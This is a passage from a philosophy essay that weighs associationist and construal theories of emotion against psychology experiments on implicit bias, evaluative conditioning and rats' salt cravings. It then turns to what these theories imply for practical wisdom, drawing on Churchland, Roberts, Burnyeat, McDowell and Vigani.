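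Mandelbaum applies the test to implicit bias, a quick and often unwanted preference for one group over another. Psychologists often measure it with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words and faces by pressing keys. If someone is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when black faces do, psychologists infer an automatic preference for white people. Mandelbaum suspects that such preferences are unconscious beliefs, although most psychologists have assumed that they are associations.

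An associationist who believes only in bare links has to predict that new information won't change a learned feeling until new experience matches it. She should also expect feelings to combine by something like addition, so victims of injustice would tend to evoke negative feelings, since most of what people hear about them is bad. Kurdi and colleagues (2023) note that on some influential theories, people who speak well of a victim might still evaluate her negatively without meaning to.

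Construal theorists predict that a feeling will change when the person comes to see the situation differently. This prediction risks being empty. If her feeling changes, they can say that she saw things differently, and if it doesn't, they can say that she went on seeing them the same way, like the passenger who is afraid of flying. They need evidence of how she sees the situation other than the feeling itself.

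As in the case of the jealous husband, a Humean who links feelings to whole thoughts makes nearly the same prediction as a construal theorist. The experiments therefore provide much better evidence against the simplest associationism than for choosing between Hume and Roberts.

### The enemy of my enemy

Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from a 2005 experiment by Gawronski and colleagues. They showed people a photograph of a stranger, whom we can call Adam, along with statements about him that were either all good or all bad. Then they introduced a second stranger, Ben, and told people whether Adam liked or disliked him. Finally, they measured people's automatic reactions to Ben. Mandelbaum discusses three of the combinations:

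| What people heard about Adam | Adam's attitude to Ben | What adding up the feelings predicts | Automatic reaction to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good things | Likes him | Positive | Positive |
| Bad things | Dislikes him | Negative | Positive |
| Bad things | Likes him | Roughly neutral | Negative |

An associationist could suggest that one link sometimes blocks another. Mandelbaum answers that blocking might explain why people don't dislike Ben, but not why they like him. This seems right, because people's reactions depended on how Adam's character and attitude fit together, and adding up feelings doesn't account for that.

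The result doesn't refute the Humean, though. People may think of Ben as someone a nasty man can't stand, and find that thought pleasant. Mandelbaum himself allows that a feeling can be attached to a whole proposition. So he may have shown that quick likes and dislikes draw on structured thoughts, but not that they are anything more than feelings linked to those thoughts.

Mandelbaum's other evidence is weaker. Briñol and colleagues gave people either strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors. The strong ones mentioned better teaching and classes 25% smaller, while the weak ones mentioned looking trendy and giving the current professors more time to themselves. Both versions mentioned African American professors equally often, but people who read the strong arguments had more positive scores on a race IAT afterwards. Similarly, people's scores for vegetables improved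 after they read about vitamins, but not after they read that vegetables look beautiful on plates at weddings. Mandelbaum concludes that the strength of the argument made the difference. But the strong arguments also described more pleasant things, and a student may feel better about smaller classes than about a trendy university. To rule this out, the experiment would need arguments that differ in strength but are equally pleasant to think about.

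Sechrist and Stangor told white students either that 81% of their peers agreed with their racial attitudes or that most disagreed. Each student then went into a waiting room where an African American was sitting. Students low in prejudice sat closer to him if they thought their peers agreed with them than if they thought their peers disagreed, while students high in prejudice sat further away if they thought their peers agreed. Agreement is pleasant, so if the students were only adding up feelings, it should have brought the prejudiced ones closer too. Where someone sits could be a deliberate choice, but the researchers found a matching pattern in how quickly people recognized stereotypical words.

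### The man who broke into his neighbours' houses

Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson ran experiments that control for pleasantness. According to the British Psychological Society's magazine, *The Psychologist*, 200 participants read a 26-screen story. As Mann and Ferguson describe it in *How Does Reinterpretation Influence Our First Impressions?* (2016), a man called Francis West breaks into his neighbours' homes, does a lot of damage and takes precious things from the bedrooms. Readers formed a bad impression of him, both in what they said and in their measured automatic reactions. When some of them then learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children, their automatic reactions to him went from negative to positive.

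Other readers learned instead that West had once jumped in front of a subway train to save a baby. Mann explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people in a pilot test had rated this rescue just as positively as the one from the fire. Learning about the subway rescue made readers' automatic reactions less negative but didn't reverse them.

Suppose a reader has learned ten bad details about West, each worth −1, and that either rescue is worth +6. If she simply adds up her feelings, she should end at −4 whichever rescue she hears about. But if the fire also changes each detail from −1 to +1, she ends at +16. Adding can't explain the difference between the two groups, because the fire worked better by changing the significance of what readers already knew.

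The full paper, *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015), reports seven experiments. The reversal appeared on more than one measure of automatic reactions and lasted at least three days. It happened only when people had at least moderate mental resources free to think about the news. People who said the news had changed the meaning of the earlier story also changed their automatic reactions more, and merely thinking hard about the story didn't account for this. This is some of the independent evidence that construal theorists need, although people's reports of how they see something may not be very accurate.

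A single fact can sometimes reverse a person's reaction without the person reinterpreting anything. Cone and Ferguson found that people who had come to like a man turned against him at once, even on measures of automatic reactions, when they learned that he was a child molester. Reversing a negative reaction is harder. When people learned that a moderately disliked man had given a kidney to a child he didn't know, they disliked him less, but their automatic reaction to him was still negative. Mann and Ferguson suggest that people often treat bad news about someone as more important than good news.

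Learning why someone did harm may not change every feeling about him. *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors* (Korkmaz and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports two experiments in which people who learned of a good reason for a harmful act came to evaluate the person positively but still associated him with threat. That association may have been reasonable, because someone who will smash a door to save a child from a fire is capable of smashing doors. The result therefore doesn't have to mean that reasoning failed to change an old association.

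### Pairings and sentences

Evaluative conditioning seems to be the associationist's strongest case. An experimenter shows people an unfamiliar brand of soda with pleasant pictures, and afterwards they like the soda better. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 214 studies, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found a moderate average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, so people do acquire likes and dislikes this way. But the effect was larger when participants were aware of which things had been paired.

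The psychologist Jan De Houwer goes much further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that all supposedly associative learning consists of forming and evaluating propositions, such as *this soda goes with nice pictures*. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning*, an eye-tracking study, cites support for this view. Distracting people from the pairings disrupts the conditioning, and some experiments find it only in people who know or can remember which things were paired. But awareness made less difference in experiments that used things with both good and bad sides.

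De Houwer's view explains why awareness of a pairing matters better than it explains why the pairing changes what people like. If I notice that a soda keeps appearing next to puppies, it isn't obvious why I should like the soda. One possible reason is that people take the pairing as a sign that the two things are alike. *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and De Houwer, 2018) tested this idea in five preregistered studies with 747 people. The researchers reasoned that things shown close together should seem similar and things shown far apart should seem different. Pairing changed people's likes in every study, and absolute distance affected how much. Relative distance, meaning whether a pair was closer together than other pairs, did not, and the researchers concluded that they had no strong support for their theory.

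If learned attitudes depend on propositions, one might expect a sentence to produce them as well as a series of pairings does. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites studies in which reading an evaluative statement produced a stronger automatic attitude than repeated exposure to pairings. Mann and colleagues (2019) conditioned 2,124 participants to dislike something by pairing it with screams, then tried to undo the conditioning with verbal statements. The statements changed the participants' automatic evaluations, and the change was still there a day later.

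However, Kurdi and Banaji (2019) found that what people learned from statements faded, while what they learned from pairings remained stable. This could mean that pairings produce a different kind of mental structure, or that people remember twenty pairings better than one statement, whatever form the memory takes.

*Reducing unwanted trauma memories by imaginal exposure or autobiographical memory elaboration* compared two ways of working on a bad memory, repeated exposure and elaboration. People saw picture stories, some of them distressing. They then rated neutral objects that had come before the distressing pictures lower than objects from neutral stories, at −3.30 against −1.18 on average (η² = 0.065, or roughly 6.5% of the variation). This difference was large in a control group (η² = 0.257), but it wasn't significant in people who had gone back over the story in imagination, which resembles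 extinction, or in people who had elaborated their memory of it. However, the contrast between the control group and the other two was small (η² = 0.026, p = 0.038). Since both methods seemed to help, the experiment doesn't show whether the conditioned dislike was a bare link or a thought.

### Salt and stress

People in West's studies received new information, but a learned feeling can also reverse without new information when the learner's needs change.

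Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied this with 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, the rats received a squirt of water in the mouth that was about as salty as the Dead Sea. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

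After at least 50 such pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that mimicked a severe lack of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day, the experimenters presented the lever without salt. The rats approached it almost at once, then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They showed no new interest in the lever that predicted nothing, so they hadn't just become keen on levers in general. Once the rats had recovered their sodium, the salt lever lost some of its attraction.

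This result is hard to reconcile with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which says that what an animal has learned about a cue changes only after a trial with an unexpected outcome. Intense salt had always tasted disgusting to these rats, yet they wanted the lever as soon as they saw it again. If they had simply linked the lever to disgust, they should have kept avoiding it until they tasted the salt again.

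But associationists needn't give up links altogether. The lever could be linked to the salty *taste*, and the body's current needs could determine whether the thought of that taste is attractive. Robinson and Berridge think something like this happens. They use a formula from Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out anything the animal expects later, it comes to this:

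value of the cue now = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) depends on the animal's present state. If that state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and a shortage of sodium raises κ to 20, the value becomes −2 + 3.0, or about 1. The rat now wants the lever, although its old learning is intact. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* similarly adds a drive term to a learning model, based on how far the body is from its proper balance.

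The salt experiment therefore exposes a gap in Mandelbaum's test. A reaction can reverse while the link behind it stays the same, because a later step in producing the reaction has changed. The rats' reaction also changed because of an injection, not because they were given a reason. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which rats short of sodium didn't perform acts that would have got them salt until they had tasted it again in that state. So the rats' attraction to a cue didn't always lead them to act to get the salt.

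The result is still interesting for Roberts's account, because he thinks construals depend on concerns as well as on how a situation looks. The lever still predicts salt, but now that it needs salt, the rat is a little like someone who has begun to care about something.

Researchers can use films to change how people view an event while keeping the event the same. In 1964, Speisman, Lazarus and colleagues altered the commentary on a stressful film, which changed how stressed viewers became. *The self control of emotional reactions to stressful film* (1972) describes this and several later studies as changing viewers' appraisal of what they saw, meaning their evaluation of its importance. An appraisal in this sense is quite close to what Roberts means by a construal. But a reassuring commentary can also soothe viewers without changing their appraisal, so this kind of study needs something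 like the subway rescue, in this case an equally soothing commentary that doesn't change what the events mean.

The 1972 paper also warns that reducing an emotion may be bad for the person or for society. If a viewer learns to watch cruelty calmly because the narrator made it sound harmless, the viewer's feeling has responded to information but become less fitting.

### Impressions that survive correction

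People sometimes accept a correction but go on feeling much as before. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) had people read about two imaginary groups, one of which massacred the other. The experimenters then said they had mixed up the groups' names. People immediately reversed their stated opinions, but their automatic reactions hardly changed and still favored the group they now believed had carried out the massacre.

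People knew the right answer, but their quick feelings still followed the old names. This is a problem for the view that automatic reactions are ordinary beliefs. It may be a bigger problem for the hope that they respond to moral significance, because the correction concerned who had done what to whom, and indignation depends on that.

The fire may have succeeded where the correction failed because it gave readers a new way to see the same man doing the same things. People who learned about the mistake with the names had to move a whole story from one group to the other. *When and How Implicit First Impressions Can Be Updated*, a review of this research, lists three kinds of information that can quickly change a first impression: information that is highly revealing about the person, information that is believable, and information that reframes what one already knew. A story about an experimenter's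 mistake doesn't reframe anything, and some people may not have fully believed it.

Retractions don't always fail, either. In *Did he or didn't he?*, people read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from his acquaintances. Most of the statements were neutral, but some people also read a negative one, which the experimenters later withdrew. The paper reports mixed evidence that the withdrawn statement kept affecting people's impressions of him.

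Other learned reactions also resist change. In *Contextual modulation of appearance-trait learning*, Over, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in experiments with 640 people that learned links between a person's appearance and character depend on the context and persist despite contrary evidence. Similarly, the person who was sick after eating lutefisk still feels queasy about it after she hears about the poisoned sauce. Oddly, the rats in the salt experiment lost their disgust without any new information.

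But a feeling's persistence is not enough to show that it is a bare association, because bare associations are supposed to weaken through extinction. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* reports seven experiments in which people acquired strong likes and dislikes in two ways, one of them an operant form of evaluative conditioning. There was little evidence that extinction reduced either kind. Counterconditioning reduced people's stated likes and dislikes of the operant kind in the one experiment that tested this, but it did not reduce the other kind.

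By Mandelbaum's criteria, a liking that neither extinction nor counterconditioning can change is probably not a mere association. Someone who came to believe a soda is good after seeing it with puppies may see no reason to change her mind when it appears without them. But some associationists think extinction leaves the old association in place and adds a new one that competes with it. If so, many conditioned likings should persist even if they are mere associations, which makes Mandelbaum's test harder to apply.

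### How associationists can reply

An associationist can say that reinterpreting a story supplies new pairings. When a reader learns about the fire, she goes back over the broken doors and damaged rooms and connects each with the rescue. In a minute she may have a dozen pleasant experiences of Francis West. On this view, her feelings about him change through ordinary counterconditioning in her imagination.

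This could be tested by varying how many break-ins readers have to go back over and how much time they have to do so. If reinterpretation works through pairings, the change should be larger with more break-ins and more time. If it works through an inference, the change should be complete as soon as readers understand what West was doing. Mann and Ferguson's finding that people need some mental resources to reinterpret doesn't help much to distinguish the two, since going back over a story and drawing an inference both take effort.

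Even if the associationist is right about the timing, the account has to concede that the pairings presuppose understanding. The reader can pair the broken doors with a rescue only because she understands that a man might break a door to reach a child, since a fire and a broken door don't amount to a rescue by themselves. The pairings may still explain how her feeling comes to match what she already understands.

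Associationists can also say that people have two systems, one that forms links and one that reasons. Older versions of this view kept the systems apart, so that reasoning could change what people say but not their automatic reactions. The Francis West studies count strongly against that. *Implicit Stereotype Intensification and Reversal* (2019) contrasts De Houwer's single propositional process with a newer theory by Gawronski and Bodenhausen, on which associative and propositional processes are separate but interact. This newer theory can accommodate both the Francis West results and the results for the two groups whose names the experimenters mixed up. But De Houwer's theory can too, because he allows that a single propositional process may give different results when people have to respond quickly.

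If each side can explain every result afterwards, the results don't support either of them very much. Proponents of each theory need to say beforehand when a reaction will change. Memory is a promising place to look. If people like the soda better even when they don't remember what it appeared with, it is harder to argue that they are relying on a proposition about the pairing. *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) develops and validates a task for studying this. However, participants report what they *feel* they remember, and someone could have an unconscious belief about the soda without any feeling of remembering. Mandelbaum thinks that many beliefs are like this.

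Measurement is also a problem. Calanchini and colleagues analysed data from over 20,000 people in tests of 17 ways to reduce implicit bias. A score can change because people's associations have changed, or because people have become better at controlling how those associations affect their answers. Mandelbaum's argument depends on changes in the associations themselves. On another common measure, people may also respond more deliberately than its designers intended. *Updating Implicit Impressions* (Mann, Cone and colleagues, 2019) examined how this affects research on first impressions. Mann and Ferguson's use of several measures is somewhat reassuring.

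Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, concludes that strong evidence is incompatible with both the usual associative view of implicit bias and newer views that reject association. This conclusion seems sensible. Quick likes and dislikes are not all bare links that people simply add up, because the results for Ben and Francis West would then be very hard to explain. But some look much more like bare links than like beliefs, and one person can easily have both kinds of reaction to the same man. This does not settle whether people acquire their feelings by association, a question Mandelbaum sets aside.

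### Which reasons the feelings respond to

Responding to information requires much less than grasping moral significance. The prejudiced students who sat further away after hearing that their peers agreed with them were responding to information, but they treated other people's prejudice as evidence for their own. The students who warmed to the hiring of African American professors had heard good arguments, but the arguments Mandelbaum reports were about class sizes and the quality of teaching. A student could find them persuasive without caring whether the university treated anyone fairly.

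The readers who changed their minds about Francis West come closest to moral understanding. They responded to what he was trying to do, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without some idea of rescuing someone. *The Psychologist* suggests, based on the experiments, that truly understanding the humanity behind an action may be the way to forgiveness. That goes well beyond the results, which show that people's automatic reactions to West moved from negative to positive, but not whether readers forgave him, admired him or were relieved about the children. Forgiveness, admiration and relief differ in the ways that Roberts thinks matter.

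It also isn't clear that West's motive changed readers' reactions. The fire gave him a good motive, but it also gave the story a good outcome. An experiment could separate the two by changing the story so that West broke in to steal, knew nothing about the fire, and left a door open through which the children escaped. If readers' automatic reactions became just as positive, they would be responding to the children's survival and not to anything good in him. In another version, he could rush in to save the children and find nobody there. If readers warmed to him in this version but not as a burglar, their feelings would depend on whether he meant to help, as gratitude does, and not just on gladness about the outcome. Even then, a reader might react correctly to good and bad motives without knowing why they matter.

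## What each account says about practical wisdom

Suppose the woman with the watch had an excellent upbringing and her feelings are nearly always right. She warms to kind people and recoils from bribes. If she heard about Francis West and the burning houses, she would change her mind about him at once. Construal theorists think she may still lack part of practical wisdom. Associationists have to say either that she lacks nothing or that more training could supply what she lacks.

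### A stock of trained responses

On an associationist account, a wise person has many well-trained likes and dislikes, and she discriminates finely between the situations that trigger them and those that don't. Someone who disliked every payment would be no wiser than someone who disliked none, so a wise person has to be able to tell a bribe from a tip, a fee or a birthday present. She learns this from experience, including other people's praise and scolding. This fits Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can be good at geometry but don't seem to be practically wise, because wisdom concerns particular situations and they haven't met many yet.

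Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws heavily on neuroscience, developed a detailed version of this idea in the 1990s. In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998), he compares moral learning to the training of artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Such a network can learn to recognize faces, for example, roughly as follows:

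1. The network responds to each example with a pattern of activity across its units. One can think of the pattern as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units.
2. When the network gives a wrong answer, the training procedure slightly adjusts the connections to reduce the error.
3. After many examples, similar cases produce nearby points, which cluster around a typical case, or prototype.
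4. The network treats a new case like the prototype it is closest to.

Churchland thinks that children learn to recognize lies, thefts, betrayals and kindnesses by forming prototypes of them, without being given definitions. An ambiguous case lies between two prototypes. People who argue about it draw attention to different features, each hoping to move the other towards a different prototype. Churchland says more about recognizing situations than about feelings towards them, so an associationist would need to add that each prototype comes with a like or dislike.

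A toy version of this could score each gift from 0 to 1 on two features, how much the giver wants in return and how secretive he is. A typical kindness is at (0.1, 0.1) and a typical bribe at (0.9, 0.8). When the woman first gets the watch, she might place it at (0.2, 0.3), a distance of 0.22 from kindness and 0.86 from bribery. After the news about the time sheets, it moves to (0.9, 0.3), which is 0.82 from kindness and 0.50 from bribery. Her response changes at once, although she has learned nothing new about gifts in general.

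The same prototypes barely separate a surprise party from a bribe. A friend who wants nothing in return but keeps his plans very quiet, at (0.1, 0.9), is 0.80 from kindness and 0.81 from bribery. More training could fix this by teaching her that secrecy matters mainly when the giver wants something. It is harder to explain where the score for what the giver wants comes from. Recognizing a bribe is mostly a matter of working out what the giver wants, and the toy version assumes this has already been done. A real network would have to learn to do it from much messier information.

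### The doctor at the door

Roberts connects practical wisdom with emotion in three ways. He thinks emotions are the most vivid form of a wise person's moral perception, that she can judge emotions (including her own), and that she knows how to correct bad ones. His example of someone with only part of this wisdom is Mr Losberne, the doctor in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*.

Losberne is driving towards London with Oliver when Oliver recognizes the house where burglars planned to rob the Maylies. The doctor tumbles out of the coach and kicks at the door like a madman. An angry stranger opens it, and Losberne achieves nothing. Afterwards he calls himself an ass, because he could have done nothing on his own even if the right men had been there. Dickens says the doctor had acted on impulse all his life and everyone who knew him loved him for it.

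Roberts thinks Losberne's excitement was a noble emotion that let him see a real chance to right an injustice and vindicate Oliver, which a less passionate man might have missed. But Losberne acts on his impulses uncritically, and gets away with it because they are so good. Roberts contrasts him with the poet Richard Savage, who by Samuel Johnson's account was just as uncritical of his impulses, though his were petty and childish.

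Losberne is an awkward case for an associationist because he looks like a success of moral training. More training of the same kind might not help him, because if his impulses have always earned him respect, error-driven learning would do little to change them. He discovers his mistake by imagining what would have happened if the burglars had been at home. An associationist can allow for this with a model-based learner, and can also say that Losberne might learn to feel uneasy about his own excitement, much as he might about a steep staircase.

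Roberts would welcome the unease. He denies that the intellect judges emotions from outside them, and thinks Losberne's "I am an ass!" expresses dismay and regret as well as a judgement. A man who holds back because he realizes his excitement could carry him into useless danger also feels a mild fear, which Roberts calls caution. But a general unease about excitement would be a poor substitute for judgement. Losberne's excitement was right about the injustice but wrong about what to do, so he needs to be able to separate the two.

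Judging other people's emotions takes sympathy, by which Roberts means the ability to enter imaginatively into someone's attitude, whether or not one approves of it. In Henry James's *The Europeans*, Mr Wentworth can't understand why his daughter wants to marry a cheerful bohemian painter. He can see that she is unhappy with her life at home, but he cares about almost nothing except duty, so gaiety and adventure don't strike him as worth wanting. A wise reader of *Madame Bovary* knows what Emma's longings are like and still thinks them foolish. If the reader simply added her sympathy to her disapproval, she would feel lukewarm about Emma rather than understand her.

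Roberts thinks that meeting more kinds of people, or reading more novels, could have helped Mr Wentworth by giving him more things to care about. Associationists can agree with this advice. Greene gives much the same advice when he requires intuitions to come from a representative set of cases.

Roberts illustrates the ability to correct emotions with the Puritan poet Anne Bradstreet. After her house burned down, she grieved whenever she passed the ruins and remembered where her trunk and chest had stood. She then scolded herself for setting her hope on "mold'ring dust" and reminded herself of the house God had prepared for her in heaven. Roberts sees this as a skill she had probably acquired through long practice. An associationist might say that she was pairing a painful thought with a pleasant one. Many readers will doubt that her grief needed correcting. Skill at changing one's emotions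 is part of wisdom only if one changes them for the better, and the skill doesn't determine which changes are better.

### Moods that spread

According to Roberts, a wise person also knows how caffeine, alcohol and lack of sleep can affect her feelings. If passing moods constantly alter people's emotions, perhaps nobody can train their emotions to be reliably fitting. Ke sets out this challenge in *Developing Appropriate Emotions* and tries to answer it. Ke imagines a man called Adam who, when he is in a good mood, feels more compassion for someone who has collapsed than he does when he is in a bad mood, although the person needs help just as much.

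Psychologists distinguish integral affect, which comes from the matter at hand, from incidental affect, which a person carries over from something else. People easily confuse the two because they tend to assume a feeling is about whatever they are attending to. Ke describes experiments by Västfjäll and colleagues in which people could help one child but not six others. Learning about the six made people feel less compassion for the child they could help and less warm glow about helping.

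Ke treats the bad feelings about the six as irrelevant to helping the one. That is a little hasty, since sadness about the six is fitting. It seems wrong only in that it made people feel less for the one. But bad feelings from pictures unrelated to children had the same effect, and those feelings were clearly irrelevant.

Ke answers that people can learn emotion differentiation, the skill of identifying the specific emotion they are feeling as they feel it. Someone who knows that she feels dread, and not just bad, can use what she knows about the usual causes of dread to help work out where the feeling came from. Cameron and colleagues (2013) found that incidental disgust led people who lacked this skill to condemn cultural practices more harshly, but did not affect people who had it. When the researchers trained people in the skill, the effect also disappeared.

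Ke acknowledges in a note that several studies have failed to replicate the finding that incidental disgust makes moral judgements harsher. If the effect isn't real, the experiment can't show that training removes it, but the challenge is also weaker, at least for disgust. And even if training did work in one experiment, that wouldn't show that people can keep up the skill for years and in all sorts of situations, as a virtue requires.

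It's also unclear whether the skill improves emotions or only judgements. In an experiment Ke cites, people who dismissed their anger as irrelevant to a judgement stayed just as angry as those who didn't. Ke thinks knowing where a feeling comes from can still separate a muddled feeling into several, each about the right thing. Adam would then feel compassion for the person on the ground and irritation about his morning. That is plausible, but making fewer errors in judgement doesn't show that it happens.

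Associationists can easily explain why moods cause trouble, because a feeling with no meaning of its own could become associated with whatever is nearby. Ke's remedy suits the construal theorist better, because it requires people to have concepts of particular emotions and to know what typically causes them. This is close to the attunement to the grammar of emotions that *Emotions, Character, and Associationist Psychology* counts as part of wisdom.

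### What practice teaches

Aristotle held that people acquire virtues of character by habituation, becoming just by doing just things. Philosophers disagree about what people learn from this practice. Smith (1988) explains that habituation can look mechanical because it works on an irrational element in the soul, so one might suppose that it involves no thinking. On this reading, parents get a boy to share his sweets and reward him until he finds sharing pleasant. Only later does he understand, through reason, why sharing was a good idea. This is nearly the same as Mill's account of how people come to love virtue.

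Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, rejects this reading. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because", or between knowing that an act is noble or just and understanding why it is. Aristotle expected students to have "the that" before they came to his lectures, and said that people acquire some starting points by habituation. Burnyeat concludes that habituation is a way of coming to *know* something. For the boy, it might go like this:

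1. His parents tell him that sharing is just, and he takes their word for it.
2. They guide him to share, again and again.
3. He comes to enjoy sharing for what it is, namely a just thing to do.
4. He has now learned for himself that sharing is just, and can say so in a way that a child who has merely heard it cannot.
5. He still lacks "the because", which he needs for practical wisdom and therefore for full virtue.

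The boy ends up enjoying sharing on both the mechanical reading and Burnyeat's, but the two readings differ about what he enjoys. Suppose he is happily handing round a bag of sweets when he learns that his friend stole them from a smaller child. The news should spoil his enjoyment if he enjoys sharing because it is just, but he should go on enjoying it for a while if practice has merely attached pleasure to handing round sweets.

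Burnyeat's account seems circular. The boy is supposed to learn that sharing is just by enjoying it as just, but he can't enjoy it that way unless he already sees it as just. Burnyeat can answer that the boy first uses the word "just" on trust, and that practice gradually gives it meaning for him. This is reasonable, but it would work equally well for bad teaching. A child of swindlers could hear that cheating strangers is clever and brave, practise it, and come to enjoy it as clever and brave. Burnyeat says that the well-brought-up boy discovers that what he was told is *true*, but the pleasure can't be what makes this a discovery, because the swindlers' child would feel much the same.

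Sherman (1989), in *The Fabric of Character*, argues that most accounts of moral education in Aristotle neglect its cognitive side. She holds that moral perception and choice are part of character and that education has to develop them, so she denies that virtue is the product of mindless drill. She also points out that *stochazomai*, a verb Aristotle uses, means both aiming at a target and making an informed guess. On this view, a girl practises generosity by working out who needs what, which is hard to do mindlessly. Richard Sorabji agrees that habituation involves seeing what a situation calls for, and adds that the learner comes to like responding that way.

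Curzer (2023) separates habituation from teaching more sharply. He counts it as teaching when parents tell a child not to bang his drum while his grandmother is napping. He also denies that fastening a seatbelt without thinking results from habituation, because he thinks habitual actions are chosen. If he is right, the boy with the sweets gets both teaching and habituation, and Burnyeat has treated two processes as one.

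The mechanical reading therefore looks wrong about Aristotle. Price (2017), in a lecture handout, gives another reason to doubt it. On his interpretation, Aristotle doesn't treat pleasure as a separate feeling that an activity good of its kind might lack, so practice couldn't simply attach pleasure to the activity. But associationists don't have to agree with Aristotle, and evaluative conditioning suggests that pleasure can sometimes be attached to things.

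Mill's process and Burnyeat's could both occur in the same child. The boy may share at first because it makes his mother smile, and only later because it's fair. An associationist can describe the later stage as a pleasure linked to the thought *that this is fair*, but still has to explain how the boy learned to recognize fairness. Burnyeat, Sherman and Sorabji think he learns this through practice.

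### Wisdom without a rule book

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody could write down what a virtuous person knows as a set of rules. He thinks a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her. Her reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so her sensitivity isn't a blind habit or instinct, like a lioness's defence of her cubs. It also has to cover more than kindness, because a considerate act would sometimes violate somebody else's rights, and she must be able to see when that matters more.

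McDowell says that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong. He treats this more as obvious to an "unprejudiced eye" than as something to prove. Greene would probably not find it obvious, because he trusts the principle of saving more lives over the feelings that conflict with it.

McDowell argues that judgements can be consistent without a rule behind them. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fitted the ordinary rule, but they also fitted whatever he is doing now. Stating the rule again won't help if he understands it differently. McDowell concludes that even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts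 as doing the same thing, so moral judgement can depend on such a sense and still be rational.

This part of the argument favors Churchland, whose networks sort new cases without a stated rule. McDowell also describes moral teaching in a way that Churchland could accept. A pupil sees a few examples, hears some talk about them, and can then go on to new cases. McDowell would rather say that teaching changes which similarities the pupil is sensitive to than that the pupil guesses a hidden formula.

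But McDowell also imagines someone who continues the series correctly, writing 1,002 and 1,004, but feels cut off from what he is doing, as if "a sheer habit has usurped his reason". A woman who recoiled from every bribe without any sense that the situation gave her a reason to refuse would be rather like him, and McDowell would not call her virtuous. He doesn't require her to be articulate, though. He says it is enough if she thinks of refusing as "the thing to do", a standard many well-trained people could meet.

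The fact that practical wisdom can't be codified therefore doesn't, on its own, favour construals over trained pattern recognition. It is also consistent with Roberts's fairly exact grammar of emotions. In that grammar, gratitude requires only that a benefactor wish someone well, and a person must still judge whether a particular employer does.

McDowell says that a virtuous person sees one fact about a situation as salient, and *Virtuous Construal* (Vigani, 2019) uses the idea of construal to try to explain what that could be. Vigani considers a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. An honest woman behind him sees an occasion to help, while a dishonest one sees an occasion to get richer. Both have noticed the same facts, so Vigani proposes that they differ in how they construe the situation. She makes clear that she isn't interpreting McDowell.

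On her account, people form construals by matching what they notice to schemas, mental representations that often have a prototype structure. An apple is a more typical fruit than a tomato, and handing back a wallet is presumably a more typical case of honesty than correcting a tax return. Upbringing and practice shape the schemas, which in turn affect what the person notices. If this is right, trained pattern recognition may be how people construe things, and Roberts could accept much of Churchland's account.

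Vigani mainly aims to defend McDowell's claim that a virtuous person's temptations are silenced, not outweighed. The honest woman doesn't weigh a hundred dollars against the man's claim to his money, because in this situation the money gives her no reason to keep it. Someone who feels tempted and still returns it is only continent (self-controlled).

If virtue were the sum of learned feelings, anyone would be dishonest for a large enough reward. A woman whose dislike of dishonesty counted for −5 would return a hundred dollars if its appeal to her were +1, but keep a larger sum if its appeal were +6. An associationist can avoid this conclusion by saying that knowing the money is someone else's removes its appeal altogether, much as a lack of sodium changed the appeal of salt to Robinson and Berridge's rats.

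Critics find silencing inhuman. Jeffrey Seidman describes a shopkeeper who can save his business only by acting dishonestly, and objects that losing the shop would surely be a real loss to him. Vigani replies that a virtuous shopkeeper can grieve for his shop, but that saving it gives him no reason to be dishonest. This makes the view more believable, though few actual shopkeepers seem to fit it.

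### Attending to what matters

Wu explains silencing by attunement, by which he means a readiness to attend to something. The honest woman is ready to attend to the man's loss and not to her own opportunity, so the opportunity never moves her. Wu compares practical wisdom to medical skill. Doctors become attuned to the gist of health and disease, and wise people to what he calls moral gist. He thinks the readiness in both cases comes from knowledge of a structure, medical or ethical.

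This fills a gap in Railton's idea of attunement by explaining how training could make people quicker to notice reasons, not just quicker to react. It also makes knowledge part of the explanation. A doctor who knows how a disease develops will look for different things from one who has only seen a lot of pale patients. Similarly, a wise person might look at the time sheets because she knows what a bribe is for.

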